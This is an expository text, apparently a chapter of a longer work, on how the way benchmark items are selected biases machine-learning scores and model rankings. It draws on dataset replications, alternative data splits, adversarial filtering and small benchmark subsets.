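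Multiple-choice scores can distort comparisons between models if some depend on the answer options more than others. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks with and without the options. The strongest models could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions when shown only the options. But the smaller models depended more on having options, and their gap to larger models from the same providers widened from 10.1 to 13.4 points when the options were removed. Shortcuts may not explain all of that change, because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Even so, a hospital choosing a small model by its multiple-choice score would underestimate how much worse it performs than a larger model when no options are given.

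## Experiments that rebuild, re-split or deliberately skew the data

An audit can reveal a skew in a dataset without measuring how much the skew changes a score. To measure that effect, researchers change how they choose items and keep everything else as constant as they can. Some collect a new test set using the original procedure, others split an existing dataset differently, and others deliberately skew the training data.

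### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years, which raised concerns about adaptive overfitting. When a developer tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly due to luck. Suppose 100 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the developer tests them on 10,000 images. Chance typically moves each score by 0.4 points, so if the versions make independent errors, the best one will score about 81%. Repeating this over many rounds can inflate scores further.

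Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this effect in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures in ten categories. They copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for images uploaded in a similar period and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task. For CIFAR-10, two of the researchers did the labelling that the original makers had paid students to do.

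Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Model | Original images | New images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Top model on the original images | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Top model on the original images | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | An older method (random features) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |

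Recht and colleagues divided the change into three parts. Let L be a model's error rate, S and S′ the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions they came from. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is adaptive overfitting, the second is the difference in how the two sets of images were selected, and the third is chance. With 10,000 images, the 95% margin for chance is at most one point either way, so chance cannot explain an 11-point drop.

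To separate adaptive overfitting from selection, they compared models from different years. Later models are the product of more tuning on the old images, so if adaptive overfitting were the cause, gains on the old images should bring smaller and smaller gains on the new ones. They found no such slowdown. On ImageNet the scores fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

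A model that was one point better on the old images was therefore about 1.1 points better on the new ones, and 1.69 points better on CIFAR-10. This is good evidence against the kind of overfitting that makes progress illusory, though Recht and colleagues point out that a penalty of about the same size for every model would not affect the slope. It is less clear why repeated testing did so little harm. Developers may have been choosing among models too similar for chance to separate them, and many of the networks did make the same errors on CIFAR-10.

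That left selection as the main suspected cause. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of Flickr images. The sets differed only in how they used each image's selection frequency, which is the fraction of workers who picked the image as an example of its category.

| Rule for choosing images | Average vote share | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the vote shares of the original images | 73% | −11.8 |
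| Take images with a vote share of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the images with the highest vote shares | 93% | +2.1 |

The researchers also checked the images by hand and removed wrong labels, but the voting rule still changed average accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks they tested, excluding AlexNet and models built to match it.

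### How noisy votes made the new images harder

The original images had an average vote share of 71% and the matched set 73%, so the matched images should have been about as easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that they were harder because of the matching itself. Only about ten workers had voted on each image, so its vote share was a rough estimate of the share of workers in general who would pick it.

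An invented example shows how rough estimates cause problems. Suppose there are only two kinds of image, clear and unclear. Nine in ten workers would pick a clear image, and six in ten would pick an unclear one. ImageNet's makers have already filtered their images, so 800 of every 1,000 are clear, compared with only 300 of every 1,000 raw candidates from Flickr. If ten workers vote on each image, a clear image gets exactly eight votes 19.4% of the time, and an unclear one 12.1% of the time.

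| | Clear images with eight votes | Unclear images with eight votes | Share that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet images | 155 | 24 | 87% |
| 1,000 Flickr candidates | 58 | 85 | 41% |

Replacing every eight-vote ImageNet image with an eight-vote candidate matches the vote counts exactly but yields far more unclear images. The votes are unbiased, but most candidates are unclear, so a candidate with eight votes is often an unclear image that happened to get more votes than it usually would. A model that is right on 80% of clear images and 50% of unclear ones would score 76% on the ImageNet images and 62% on their replacements.

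Engstrom and colleagues derived the size of the effect for a simple case. They assumed that true vote shares in the candidate pool follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that ImageNet's follow Beta(α + 1, β), which leans towards higher values. With n workers per image, the distribution of true vote shares in the rebuilt set is then

n/(n + α + β) × (ImageNet's distribution) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × (the pool's distribution)

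With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% (4/14) of the rebuilt set looks like the unfiltered pool. The share falls to 9% with 40 workers and approaches zero as the number of votes grows without limit.

The votes that Recht and colleagues had used to choose their images could not reveal the problem. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins, where a fair coin that lands heads ten times in a row looks the same as a two-headed one until somebody flips it again. They therefore collected about 40 fresh votes per image. The average vote share was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so people found the new images harder to recognise. Both figures were higher than before, probably because Engstrom and colleagues screened their workers more strictly. They also reran the matching with Recht and colleagues' own data. Using five votes per image instead of ten widened the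 accuracy gap from 12 points to 14, as the theory predicts.

Next they estimated how models would have scored if the new images had matched the old ones in true vote share. Reweighting by the 40 fresh votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that allowed for the remaining noise cut it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from the rebuilding procedure.

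Adaptive overfitting could account for some of the remaining 3.6 points, and so could other differences in selection. For example, two groups of judges had approved the original images, several years apart, but only one group had approved the new ones. The correction also changed the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. There is therefore no longer evidence that later models gained more on new images than on old ones, though a slope of 1 still means that they gained as much.

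The 11.7-point gap shows how much a small, unintended difference in selection can affect scores. Recht and colleagues knew the original procedure, followed it carefully and checked the average vote share, but their images were still noticeably harder than the originals. The gap doesn't measure how far ImageNet scores overstate accuracy in use, because neither test set is a fair sample of the photographs people take.

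### Old and new sources for SQuAD

Rebuilding a test set from its original source and again from a different one separates adaptive overfitting from the effect of the new source. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, did this with SQuAD, a reading test in which a model must find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They built four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia articles, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowd workers wrote the questions for all four under nearly the same instructions as for the original, and the passages had similar lengths.

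SQuAD's organisers had required developers to upload working models, so Miller and colleagues could run more than 100 of them unchanged. For comparison, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between an answer and the accepted ones on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Source of the new passages | Average drop for models | Drop for the researchers |
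|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 |

After four years of competition, scores fell very little on the new Wikipedia questions. The top model, XLNet, lost 2.7 points while a much weaker one lost 0.7, a pattern consistent with adaptive overfitting. But the researchers' own scores also fell by 2.7 points, and their answers had not been tuned to the old test. The more likely explanation is that the new questions were slightly harder or messier.

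On Reddit and Amazon passages, the models' scores fell far more than people's did, so harder questions alone do not explain the drop. SQuAD had hidden this weakness because its passages all come from Wikipedia.

Miller and colleagues tried to predict the drops from measurable differences between the sets. They reweighted the SQuAD results to match each new set's mix of answer types, sentence structures or kinds of reasoning. Answer types and sentence structures explained only a small part of the change, and kinds of reasoning explained almost none. This is discouraging for importance weighting, which needs a record of everything that influenced selection, because three sensible ways of describing a question missed most of what mattered here. More varied training data helped some models. Among the models trained on several question-answering datasets, the best beat every SQuAD model on the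 Reddit and Amazon passages, but many others did little better than models trained on SQuAD alone.

### Standard splits, random splits and harder splits

Collecting new data is expensive, so researchers have also asked whether splitting the old data differently would give more trustworthy results. Many language datasets have a standard split, which researchers share so that their scores are comparable. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested six programs that label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Each had the best reported result of its time on the standard split of a collection of Wall Street Journal articles.

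Gorman and Bedrick first reproduced the published ranking on the standard split, where every difference was statistically significant. They then retrained and retested the programs on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger's lead over LAPOS did not. On the standard split, the Stanford tagger had scored 97.35% and LAPOS 97.22%. The Stanford tagger was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits, and it was worse on two. On a re-annotated version of the articles, it was worse on 14 of the 20. Its published lead therefore depended on which articles were in the test set.

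Gorman and Bedrick recommend testing on many random splits. This protects against a lucky split but doesn't correct skew in the dataset as a whole. Shuffling individual sentences can also put sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets, so a program can learn an unusual word in training and then be tested on it. For example, "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one of the standard training articles but only once in the standard test set. Accuracy was slightly higher on the random splits, and Gorman and Bedrick suspect this overlap is why.

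Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argued that random splits make models look better than they are. They compared four ways of testing on seven language tasks:

- a random split
- a split that put the longest sentences, about a tenth of the data, in the test set
- an "adversarial" split that made the training and test parts as different as possible
- new samples from similar sources, such as another news agency or the next day's tweets

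For five of the tasks, the table gives the share of a guessing program's errors that the model avoided. A negative figure means the model did worse than guessing.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences | Adversarial split | New samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on | 96.2% | 96.0% | 94.4% | 92.7% |
| Identifying which word a sentence contains | 52.7% | 23.2% | 25.0% | 27.9% |
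| Noticing that two words have swapped places | 80.8% | 69.5% | 70.6% | 45.0% |
| Predicting the emoji in a tweet | 12.5% | 19.6% | −4.0% | 9.1% |
| Sorting headlines by topic | 68.1% | 72.0% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

Random splits overestimated performance on all seven tasks, including writing headlines and judging translations. Even the adversarial splits overestimated it on four of them. The choice of split could also reverse a comparison between two versions of a program. Removing one component from the word-labelling program lowered its score from 96.2% to 95.2% on random splits, but raised it from 92.7% to 93.0% on the new sample.

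How much this counts against random splits depends on how closely the "similar sources" matched the originals. The new samples for two of the tasks came from a different collection of books. For word labelling, they came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua instead of the Wall Street Journal, and a random split can't predict how a model will do on another publisher's text.

*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) tested programs that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "un-help-ful", in 19 languages, and reached the opposite conclusion. Scores on random splits closely matched scores on new test samples, while adversarial splits made all four types of model look worse than they were. Presumably the new words resembled the old ones more than Xinhua's reports resemble the Wall Street Journal's.

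An adversarial split therefore does not reliably correct inflated scores. It replaces one arbitrary test distribution with a harder one, and the resulting estimates can be too high or too low. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of this debate, concludes that the right split depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Søgaard and colleagues themselves prefer several independent test sets to any split, and recommend biased splits only where new data cannot be obtained.

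### Skewing the training data on purpose

In a rebuilding experiment, nobody knows exactly how the two selections differ. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by introducing the skew themselves, as Zadrozny did with charity donors. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) did the same in *INCONVENIENT* with 200 tabular datasets from many fields. They set aside half of each dataset as the test set, treating it as a fair sample of the population, and selected a total of about 15,500 skewed training sets from the other halves.

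Each skewed set contains only real records, chosen to distort the apparent effect of one or more features on the outcome. Suppose a dataset of house sales shows that larger houses cost more, and the researchers want a training set in which they seem to cost less. Their program fits a simple linear model to all the training data, then picks the sales that most contradict the pattern, such as large houses that sold for less than the model predicts and small ones that sold for more. It refits the model to those sales alone and checks whether the effect of size has reversed. If it hasn't, the program adds the next most useful sales and tries again. Other training sets exaggerate or weaken an effect instead of reversing it.

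Rezaeimanesh and colleagues trained seven standard methods on the skewed sets and on ordinary ones, and tested them all on the untouched half.

| Type of task | Measure | Average loss from skewed training | As a share of the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a category | AUC (how well the model separates categories, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) | 0.18–0.24 | 20–29% |
| Predicting a number | R² (the share of variation the model explains) | 0.35–0.45 | 53–82% |

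The ranges cover the different methods. The averages don't estimate the harm that convenience samples typically do, because Rezaeimanesh and colleagues discarded any training set that lowered performance by less than 0.1, as well as any that did no more damage than one they already had. This makes sense for a benchmark meant to be difficult, but selecting on the outcome raises the average. The program also searched for the most misleading records, which a hospital or survey company gathering convenient data does not do.

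In a smaller analysis of 27 datasets that allowed every type and strength of skew, Rezaeimanesh and colleagues varied how much of the training data the program had to keep. At the most severe setting, where it could start with as little as a tenth of the data, AUC fell by an average of 0.08–0.12 and R² by 0.09–0.23. These losses shrank steadily as the required share grew. They also depended on which feature the program targeted. Distorting an important feature lowered R² by 0.18–0.29, while distorting an unimportant one lowered it by less than 0.07.

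The experiment is more convincing about detection. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues held out a fifth of each skewed training set for validation, as developers tuning a real model would. This fifth was a random part of the skewed data, so it had the same distortion and could not reveal it. Reweighting can't help either, because the program chose records by input and outcome together. Any correction therefore requires information from outside the sample.

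A language model is one possible source. The researchers showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, the distorted effects and asked which looked implausible. On average, the five features it rated most suspicious included 37% of the five that had changed most, compared with 17% for random guessing. This may be useful as a warning, but it would miss most of the distortions.

*INCONVENIENT* measures the damage to models and leaves the test data unchanged. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, also studied damage to the test. They took real datasets with little sign of discrimination, treated them as fair, and added known kinds of bias. For label bias, they lowered the scores of a disadvantaged group before converting them into pass or fail. For selection bias, they left people out of the data in three ways, one of which was removing members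 of that group at random. They could then test every model on both the biased data and the original.

Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested on the fair data, although many researchers believe that making a model fairer must make it less accurate. Biased labels can create such a trade-off. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from a disadvantaged group deserve to pass, but prejudiced examiners passed only 30 of those 50 and none of the others. A model that passes the right 50 matches 80 of the examiners' 100 decisions and scores 80%, while a model that copies the examiners scores 100%. On fair labels, the first model would score 100% and the second 80%.

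This case involves wrong labels, not selection bias, and the difference affects the choice of remedy. Legast and colleagues found that the success of methods for reducing unfairness depended on how the bias had entered the data. A team that tests such a method on a dataset whose bias has an unknown origin therefore can't tell whether it will work on another dataset. Legast and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that the original datasets were fair, which low measured discrimination does not guarantee.

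### Do rankings survive?

A benchmark can overstate every model's score and still rank the models correctly, which is enough for a buyer who only wants to know which model is better. The ranking largely held in Recht and colleagues' and Miller and colleagues' experiments, even on Amazon reviews, where the average model lost 17 points. *Accuracy on the Line* reports the same pattern for a wide range of models and shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. When researchers plot each model's score on familiar data against its score on unfamiliar data, the points tend to fall along a line.

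Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Every image has a difficulty τ, and every classifier has a skill s. The classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy on the whole set is

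Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Two classifiers with skills of 1 and 1.5 would score 76.0% and 85.6% on a test set with μ = 0 and σ = 1. On a harder set, with μ = 0.5 and the same σ, they would score 63.8% and 76.0%. Both scores fall, but the better classifier's lead grows from under 10 points to about 12, which would also explain a slope above 1.

Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation. Its main assumption, that each classifier has a single skill, is a strong one because it means no change in the images can reverse a ranking. When models have different strengths, as the two invented search models did, a change in the mix of examples can reverse their ranking. The defence therefore works best for models built in similar ways from the same training data, as many of those on ImageNet and SQuAD were.

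A benchmark's ranking is also more reliable for large differences than for small ones. XLNet ranked first on SQuAD and fifth on the Amazon reviews. On the New York Times passages it lost nearly 10 points, against an average of 3.8 for all models. The model that ranked first on the old ImageNet images came third on the new ones. It had led the new top model by only 0.4 points on the old images, and the two were within 0.1 points of each other on the new ones. A buyer can therefore rely on the ranking more when choosing between an old model and a much newer one than when choosing among the top five.

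In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) go further and question whether the surviving rankings are good news. They are concerned about spurious correlations, patterns that help to predict the label in the training data but fail elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a model learned to recognise collapsed lungs in chest X-rays partly from the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis. Such a model could miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

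Whether a test set reveals that a model relies on a shortcut depends on which patients it includes. Suppose half the people in every test set have a collapsed lung, and no healthy person has a chest tube. Suppose also that one model checks only for the tube, while another uses the lung itself and is right 85% of the time.

| Test set | Sick patients with a tube | Tube model | Lung model |
|---|---|---|---|
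| Original hospital | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Second hospital | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Patients scanned before treatment | 0% | 50% | 85% |

The tube model's score falls on data from the second hospital, which is a new source, but the models' ranking stays the same. A researcher with only the first two test sets would conclude that the higher-scoring model generalises better. However, the ranking reverses on untreated patients, who are underrepresented in both hospitals' datasets.

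Salaudeen and colleagues derived the conditions under which a test set can expose a model's reliance on a spurious correlation, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They found that most widely used test sets for generalisation still show accuracy on the line, and concluded that these sets lack the harmful shifts they were supposed to contain. They suggest instead using data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that break old patterns.

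This reply is persuasive about tests of robustness to spurious correlations, but it does not show that every ranking that survives is suspect. If a hospital will use a model only on patients much like those in the second hospital, the tube model is more accurate there, however poor the cues it relies on. The disagreement therefore depends on how often cases in actual use break the patterns in the training data, which test sets alone can't establish.

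A single overall score can also hide failures that a test set does contain. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of items on which models with higher scores on familiar data did worse. They report that such groups sometimes made up more than half of a test set, even though models with higher scores on familiar data did better on the full set. Because the search picks items that reverse the usual pattern, finding a few of them proves little. But the items in a group also shared recognisable content, which chance would not explain. A buyer whose own cases resemble one of these groups would do better to ignore the overall ranking.

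## Test items chosen because models fail them

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for items that reverse a ranking to study them. Benchmark makers also choose items by models' results, usually to make a test harder. In adversarial filtering, they keep only the items that a chosen model, or some or most of a panel of models, gets wrong, so selection depends on the outcome being measured. When a single model is the filter, the data defect correlation for that model is as negative as it can be.

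### Two equally able models

Suppose models A and B each fail 200 of 1,000 candidate items, so both are 80% accurate, and 100 of their failures are on the same items. If a benchmark's makers keep only the 200 items that A failed, A scores 0% and B, which failed 100 of them, scores 50%.

| Items kept | Number of items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
| Those A failed | 200 | 0% | 50% |
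| Those B failed | 200 | 50% | 0% |
| Those either failed | 300 | 33% | 33% |
| Those both failed | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Keeping the items that either model failed treats A and B equally but puts both at a disadvantage against a new model. Suppose model C also fails 200 of the 1,000 items, sharing 100 failures with A and 100 with B, including 60 that all three models fail. C then fails 140 of the 300 items in the filtered test and scores 53%, against 33% for A and B, although all three score 80% on the full set. A model released after such a benchmark can therefore look better than the models used to select the items, even if it is not.

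Importance weights can't correct this, because the items that A answered correctly had no chance of being selected. If we know only that B scored 50% on A's 200 failures, B's accuracy on the whole pool could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

Companies may also select for failures unintentionally, for instance if their staff mostly review conversations that users complained about. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated language models' responses to them. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others. The resulting estimates of average satisfaction were biased, and larger samples did not reduce the bias.

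### Failures that do not repeat

Language models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some items get into a test because a model failed them by chance. Suppose a model always answers 700 of 1,000 items correctly, never answers 100 correctly, and is right half the time on the other 200. Its accuracy is 80%. On a single run it will fail the 100 it never gets right and about 100 of the uncertain ones. If the test's makers keep those 200 items and run the same model again, it will get about 50 right, so its score on them will rise from 0% to 25% even though the model hasn't changed.

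This is regression to the mean, and its size depends on the filtering rule. If the benchmark's makers run the model four times and keep only the items it fails every time, it will score about 6% on a fifth run. If they keep every item it fails at least once, it will score about 33%. A company that released an identical model under a new name could report either figure as progress on items the old model had failed.

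The same effect works in the opposite direction for the top score on a leaderboard, which is partly due to good luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. The paper's correction for it changed the top model's score by more than one point on 7 of 14 benchmarks.

### What stronger filters did to scores and rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) report the most thorough experiment on filtered tests in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered the validation sets of two inference tests, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used 18 language models in turn as filters, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and the stronger DeBERTa.

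Phang and colleagues filtered the tests with AFLite, which first trains the filter model on a small part of the training data and uses it to convert each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the converted items. If enough of the classifiers label an item correctly, AFLite removes it as too easy. It repeats this on the remaining items until a round removes very few. Phang and colleagues then trained each of the 18 models on the full training data and scored it on every filtered test.

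Stronger filters generally produced harder tests. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the unfiltered MultiNLI items. After the items were filtered with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, when guessing gives about 33%. With strong filters, scores on both inference tests fell to between about 35% and 45%, and the ranking of the models changed greatly from one filter to another. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance and the stronger ones still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

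Some of this reordering is noise. On a filtered test of 500 items, a score of 40% has a 95% margin of about 4 points either way, which covers most of a band 10 points wide. Phang and colleagues accept that rankings become more random as scores approach chance. But noise can't explain why nearly all the models fell several places in the ranking, and none rose, when the test had been filtered using a model built from the same pretrained model. This matches the invented example, in which A scores worst on the items it failed.

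Filtering also tended to keep items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each validation item in SNLI and MultiNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less they had agreed about the items that remained. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Keeping only the items that a filter model fails can turn a small rate of label error into a large one. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate items have a wrong answer recorded, and the model is right on 90% of the other 980. It fails 98 of those and is also marked wrong on all 20 mislabelled items. Wrong labels then make up 17% of the 118 items kept, compared with 2% of the original pool. If the model were right on 98% of the correctly labelled items, wrong labels would make up about half of the items kept.

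Results from later benchmarks are consistent with this. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing tasks flagged as faulty raised the average model's score on all five benchmarks it checked, as would be expected if faulty tasks are more common among the tasks that models fail.

Benchmark makers can also pay people to write new items that a model gets wrong. ANLI, an inference test, was built this way in three rounds. The writers targeted a version of BERT in the first round and versions of RoBERTa in the next two. Phang and colleagues found that most models scored at about chance on the last two rounds, but RoBERTa scored markedly below it. Random guessing would have scored higher, so RoBERTa's low score partly reflects how the writers chose the items. This is weaker evidence than the filtering results because the writers had targeted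 only two of the models tested.

The models in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the effects may be larger or smaller for today's systems. But the unfairness to the filter model should persist in some form, because it requires only that related models tend to fail the same items.

### Why makers filter, and when it is fair

A test stops being useful when every model passes it. If two models fail 10 and 20 of 1,000 items, both are right on at least 970, and those items don't help show which model is better. Dropping them leaves at most 30 items to run, and the models still differ by ten failures. Removing items that all the compared models get right never changes their ranking, although a later model might fail some of the discarded items.

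Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions. Its makers tested every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). When they released it in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%, while chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests. Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%, as Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports, so rejecting the easier questions left room to record progress that the older tests could not show. It also partly explains why the first scores were so low. The exam may also have the labelling problem described above. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) cites an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which judged about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers likely to be wrong.

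Filtering can also remove shortcuts, because an item that simple classifiers can label often contains a word that gives away the label. Phang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on AFLite-filtered data did better on other datasets. But deleting such items can create new giveaways, as Gururangan and colleagues warned.

For a fair comparison, the model used to filter the test should not be one of the compared models or a close relative of one. Phang and colleagues advise benchmark makers to test a wide range of models and not to judge a test's difficulty by the score of the model that filtered it. They suggest that filtering with a varied group of models might spread the disadvantage, but it would not stop doubtful labels from accumulating, so people need to recheck the labels that remain. Where people disagree about an answer, benchmark makers could ask a model to predict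 how their answers divide. Any model that took part in the filtering also needs fresh runs, because some of its original wrong answers may have been due to chance.

Benchmark makers can check for unfairness by comparing models from the families used for filtering with models from other families. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares 15 models from the five families used to filter its questions with 3 from other families. Instead of keeping questions that models fail, its filter keeps harmful questions that at least two of the five families refused to answer, so the bias probably favours those families.

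### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which Google researchers released in November 2026, applies this kind of selection to easy questions. It is meant to measure how reliably models answer questions that people find simple. The researchers collected popular social-media posts about elementary mistakes by AI models, used them to draw up a list of basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them.

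A question could enter Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that it was easy to explain, that ordinary people could solve it, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd. The finished exam has 544 prompts in 136 families, each consisting of one original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

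The failure rule is lenient, since a question needs only one mistake in 20 attempts to meet it. If attempts are independent, a question that models get wrong 3% of the time has a 46% chance of meeting the rule, compared with 2% for a question they get wrong 0.1% of the time.

The five best of the 18 models tested were right on 96–98% of single attempts. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and variations, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Part of this fall comes from requiring several correct answers instead of one, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed only 88.5% of the time.

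These results are good evidence that leading models still make mistakes on questions most people can answer, and that a high score on single attempts can hide those mistakes. They can also be used to roughly compare how reliable models are on such questions, but small differences are less certain because the five filtering models came from only three companies, and related models may share their weak points.

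The scores do not show how often users will meet a mistake. Faisal writes that "Even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time", but the 8% is the share of question families on which GPT-6.2 Astra was not fully consistent, and each family started from a question that some model had already failed. If 3% of the simple questions people ask met the exam's entry rule, a model that was right on 97% of those and 99.9% of the rest would be right on 99.8% overall. The 3% is invented, and finding the real figure would require a random sample of everyday questions.

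Accuracy in ordinary use could also be lower than the exam suggests. Kelly and colleagues included only questions that a model could answer in a single reply without outside tools, whereas many people give models longer tasks in which one mistake leads to others. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, but that share depends on how many visual questions the exam contains, so it doesn't show what share of users' problems are visual.

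The next items in Humanity's First Exam are also likely to be chosen because models fail them. Google launched the exam with a three-week public contest. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the contest offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail.

### Small subsets chosen from earlier models' results

Developers also use old results to make tests cheaper. Running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost more than $9,000, according to Kawano and colleagues. Several methods therefore estimate the full benchmark score from a few selected items. The aim is to reproduce the original score, not to lower it.

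The methods start from source models, whose results on every item are already known. *Anchor Points* (2023) groups items on which the source models' confidence rises and falls together, then picks the most central item in each group. The item picked from a group of 60 can count 60 times. *tinyBenchmarks* forms groups with item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing that jointly estimates each item's properties and each model's abilities. Using 100 items, less than 1% of MMLU, it estimated models' full scores with an average error under 2 points.

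This works as long as new models succeed and fail in the same patterns as old ones. If a new model gets the representative item right but fails half of the other 59, it receives credit for all 60.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, they divided the models at random into source models and new ones. In another, closer to how developers use benchmarks, the source models were the weaker half and the new models the top 30%. The table gives the average error in points for five of the methods.

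| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points (weighted) | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks (its GP-IRT version) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The second method picks items at random, then uses the source models to learn how results on those items relate to the full score. For models similar to the source models, it beat both methods that choose items carefully, which suggests that the choice of items contributes little. For stronger models, its estimates were off by more than 11 points even with 200 items, because it applied a relation learned from weaker models.

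For stronger models, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat simply averaging results on a random sample. It predicts the new model's result on every item from the source models' results, then subtracts the average prediction error, measured on a random sample. Bad predictions make it less precise but don't introduce a lasting bias. With 200 items, its advantage had almost disappeared.

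Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also conclude that no method beats averaging scores on twice as many randomly chosen items. Their average results support this for stronger models but not entirely for similar ones, where the second method was off by 2.9 points with 50 items and the average of 100 random items was off by 3.3.

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) also found that methods that learn from source models did better when the new models were similar to the source models. In its hardest test with unfamiliar models, a random sample beat all of these methods except AIPW.

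A buyer may care more about which of two models is better than about their exact scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for a subset to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 items from MMLU, the gap had to be 20 points for a random subset and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Anchor Points did best at this size, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart.

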